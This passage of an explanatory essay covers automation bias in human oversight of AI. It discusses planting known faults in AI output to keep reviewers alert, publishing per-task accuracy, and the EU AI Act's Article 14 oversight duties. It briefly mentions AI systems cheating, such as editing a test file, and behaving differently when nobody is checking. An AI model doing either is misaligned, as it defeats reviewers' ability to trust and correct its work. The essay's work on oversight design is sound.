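Reviewers who rarely see a fault may stop expecting one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments showed that people could still distinguish pictures with a tool from those without about as well as before, but had become more reluctant to report one. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert when they returned to pictures with few targets.

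Similarly, airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, and the screener then learns it was a test. A company could also insert known faults into an AI system's output and remove them before anyone used the work. The faults should include signs of cheating, such as an edited test file, as well as honest mistakes.

This remedy makes reviewers more likely to object, so it also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, and a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Out of 1,000 outputs, 40 are faulty, but the reviewer expects only one fault and catches about 7. If planted faults teach them to expect about 40, they will catch about 33 and wrongly flag about 130 sound outputs, up from one or two. The change is worthwhile, because catching 26 more faults justifies up to 520 extra false alarms. But if the system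 really produces only one fault in 1,000 outputs, the same change would waste a lot of time and prevent less than one missed fault on average. Planted faults should therefore not lead reviewers to overestimate how often the real system fails.

Planted faults also help estimate how many real faults reviewers are missing. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75%, and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 40 real faults, so around 10 got through. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. The evidence for planting faults comes mainly from people searching pictures, and reviewing long documents or computer code may be different.

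### Showing failures and publishing reliability

Showing people that a system can fail is easy, but it may make them reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a statistical model make errors avoided it even when it was more accurate than they were. In their later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Feedback is more useful when it shows people how often their own choices succeed. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, people rejected about twice as much faulty advice. Such feedback requires someone to know the right answer, and users often ask an AI system because they don't know it.

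Users need to know which kinds of question a system tends to get wrong, as well as that it makes mistakes. Suppose a system gets 99% of one kind of question right and 70% of another, and a user gets 85% of both right. If the two kinds are equally common, the system's overall accuracy is 84.5%, so a user who knows only that figure has no reason to prefer the system's answers to their own. A user who knows both figures can follow the system on the first kind and their own judgement on the second, and get 92% right overall.

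Under the third view, this is the recommended remedy, and of all the remedies there is the clearest reason to expect this one to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. People can also learn from such information quickly, as participants did in the trivia experiment by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues.

Measuring accuracy for each task is expensive. A hospital would have to test the software on its own patients' scans and repeat the tests after each update. A radiologist also can't tell from a published accuracy figure which of today's scans the software has misread. And accuracy gives little evidence of whether a system will behave well when nobody is checking, so companies should also publish how often their systems cheat.

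### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's remedy is harder to test. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to make sure that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the law, including education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October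 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat its duty on automation bias as a requirement to display a notice. Knowing about a bias does not by itself give a tired radiologist more time or make a faint bleed easier to see. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, although the organisation that uses it controls much of what causes the bias, such as workload and training. A separate article of the Act requires that organisation to choose competent overseers but does not mention automation bias.

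They also point out that over-reliance is the only bias Article 14 names, which could encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. Overseers would then reject sound advice, as with the stern warning. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge. They argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

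Other critics doubt that overseers can do what such laws expect of them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person would accept 80% of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 64%. But if both accept the same matches because they trust the same software, the second check catches almost no additional errors.

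Regulators will also have to decide whether oversight is working. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that people often cannot prove an overseer relied on the system too much, because they don't know what the right decision would have been. Planted faults would help, because the examiner knows the right answers in advance. A regulator could mix known faults with outputs that experts have confirmed are sound, and record how many of each the overseers flag under their normal workload.
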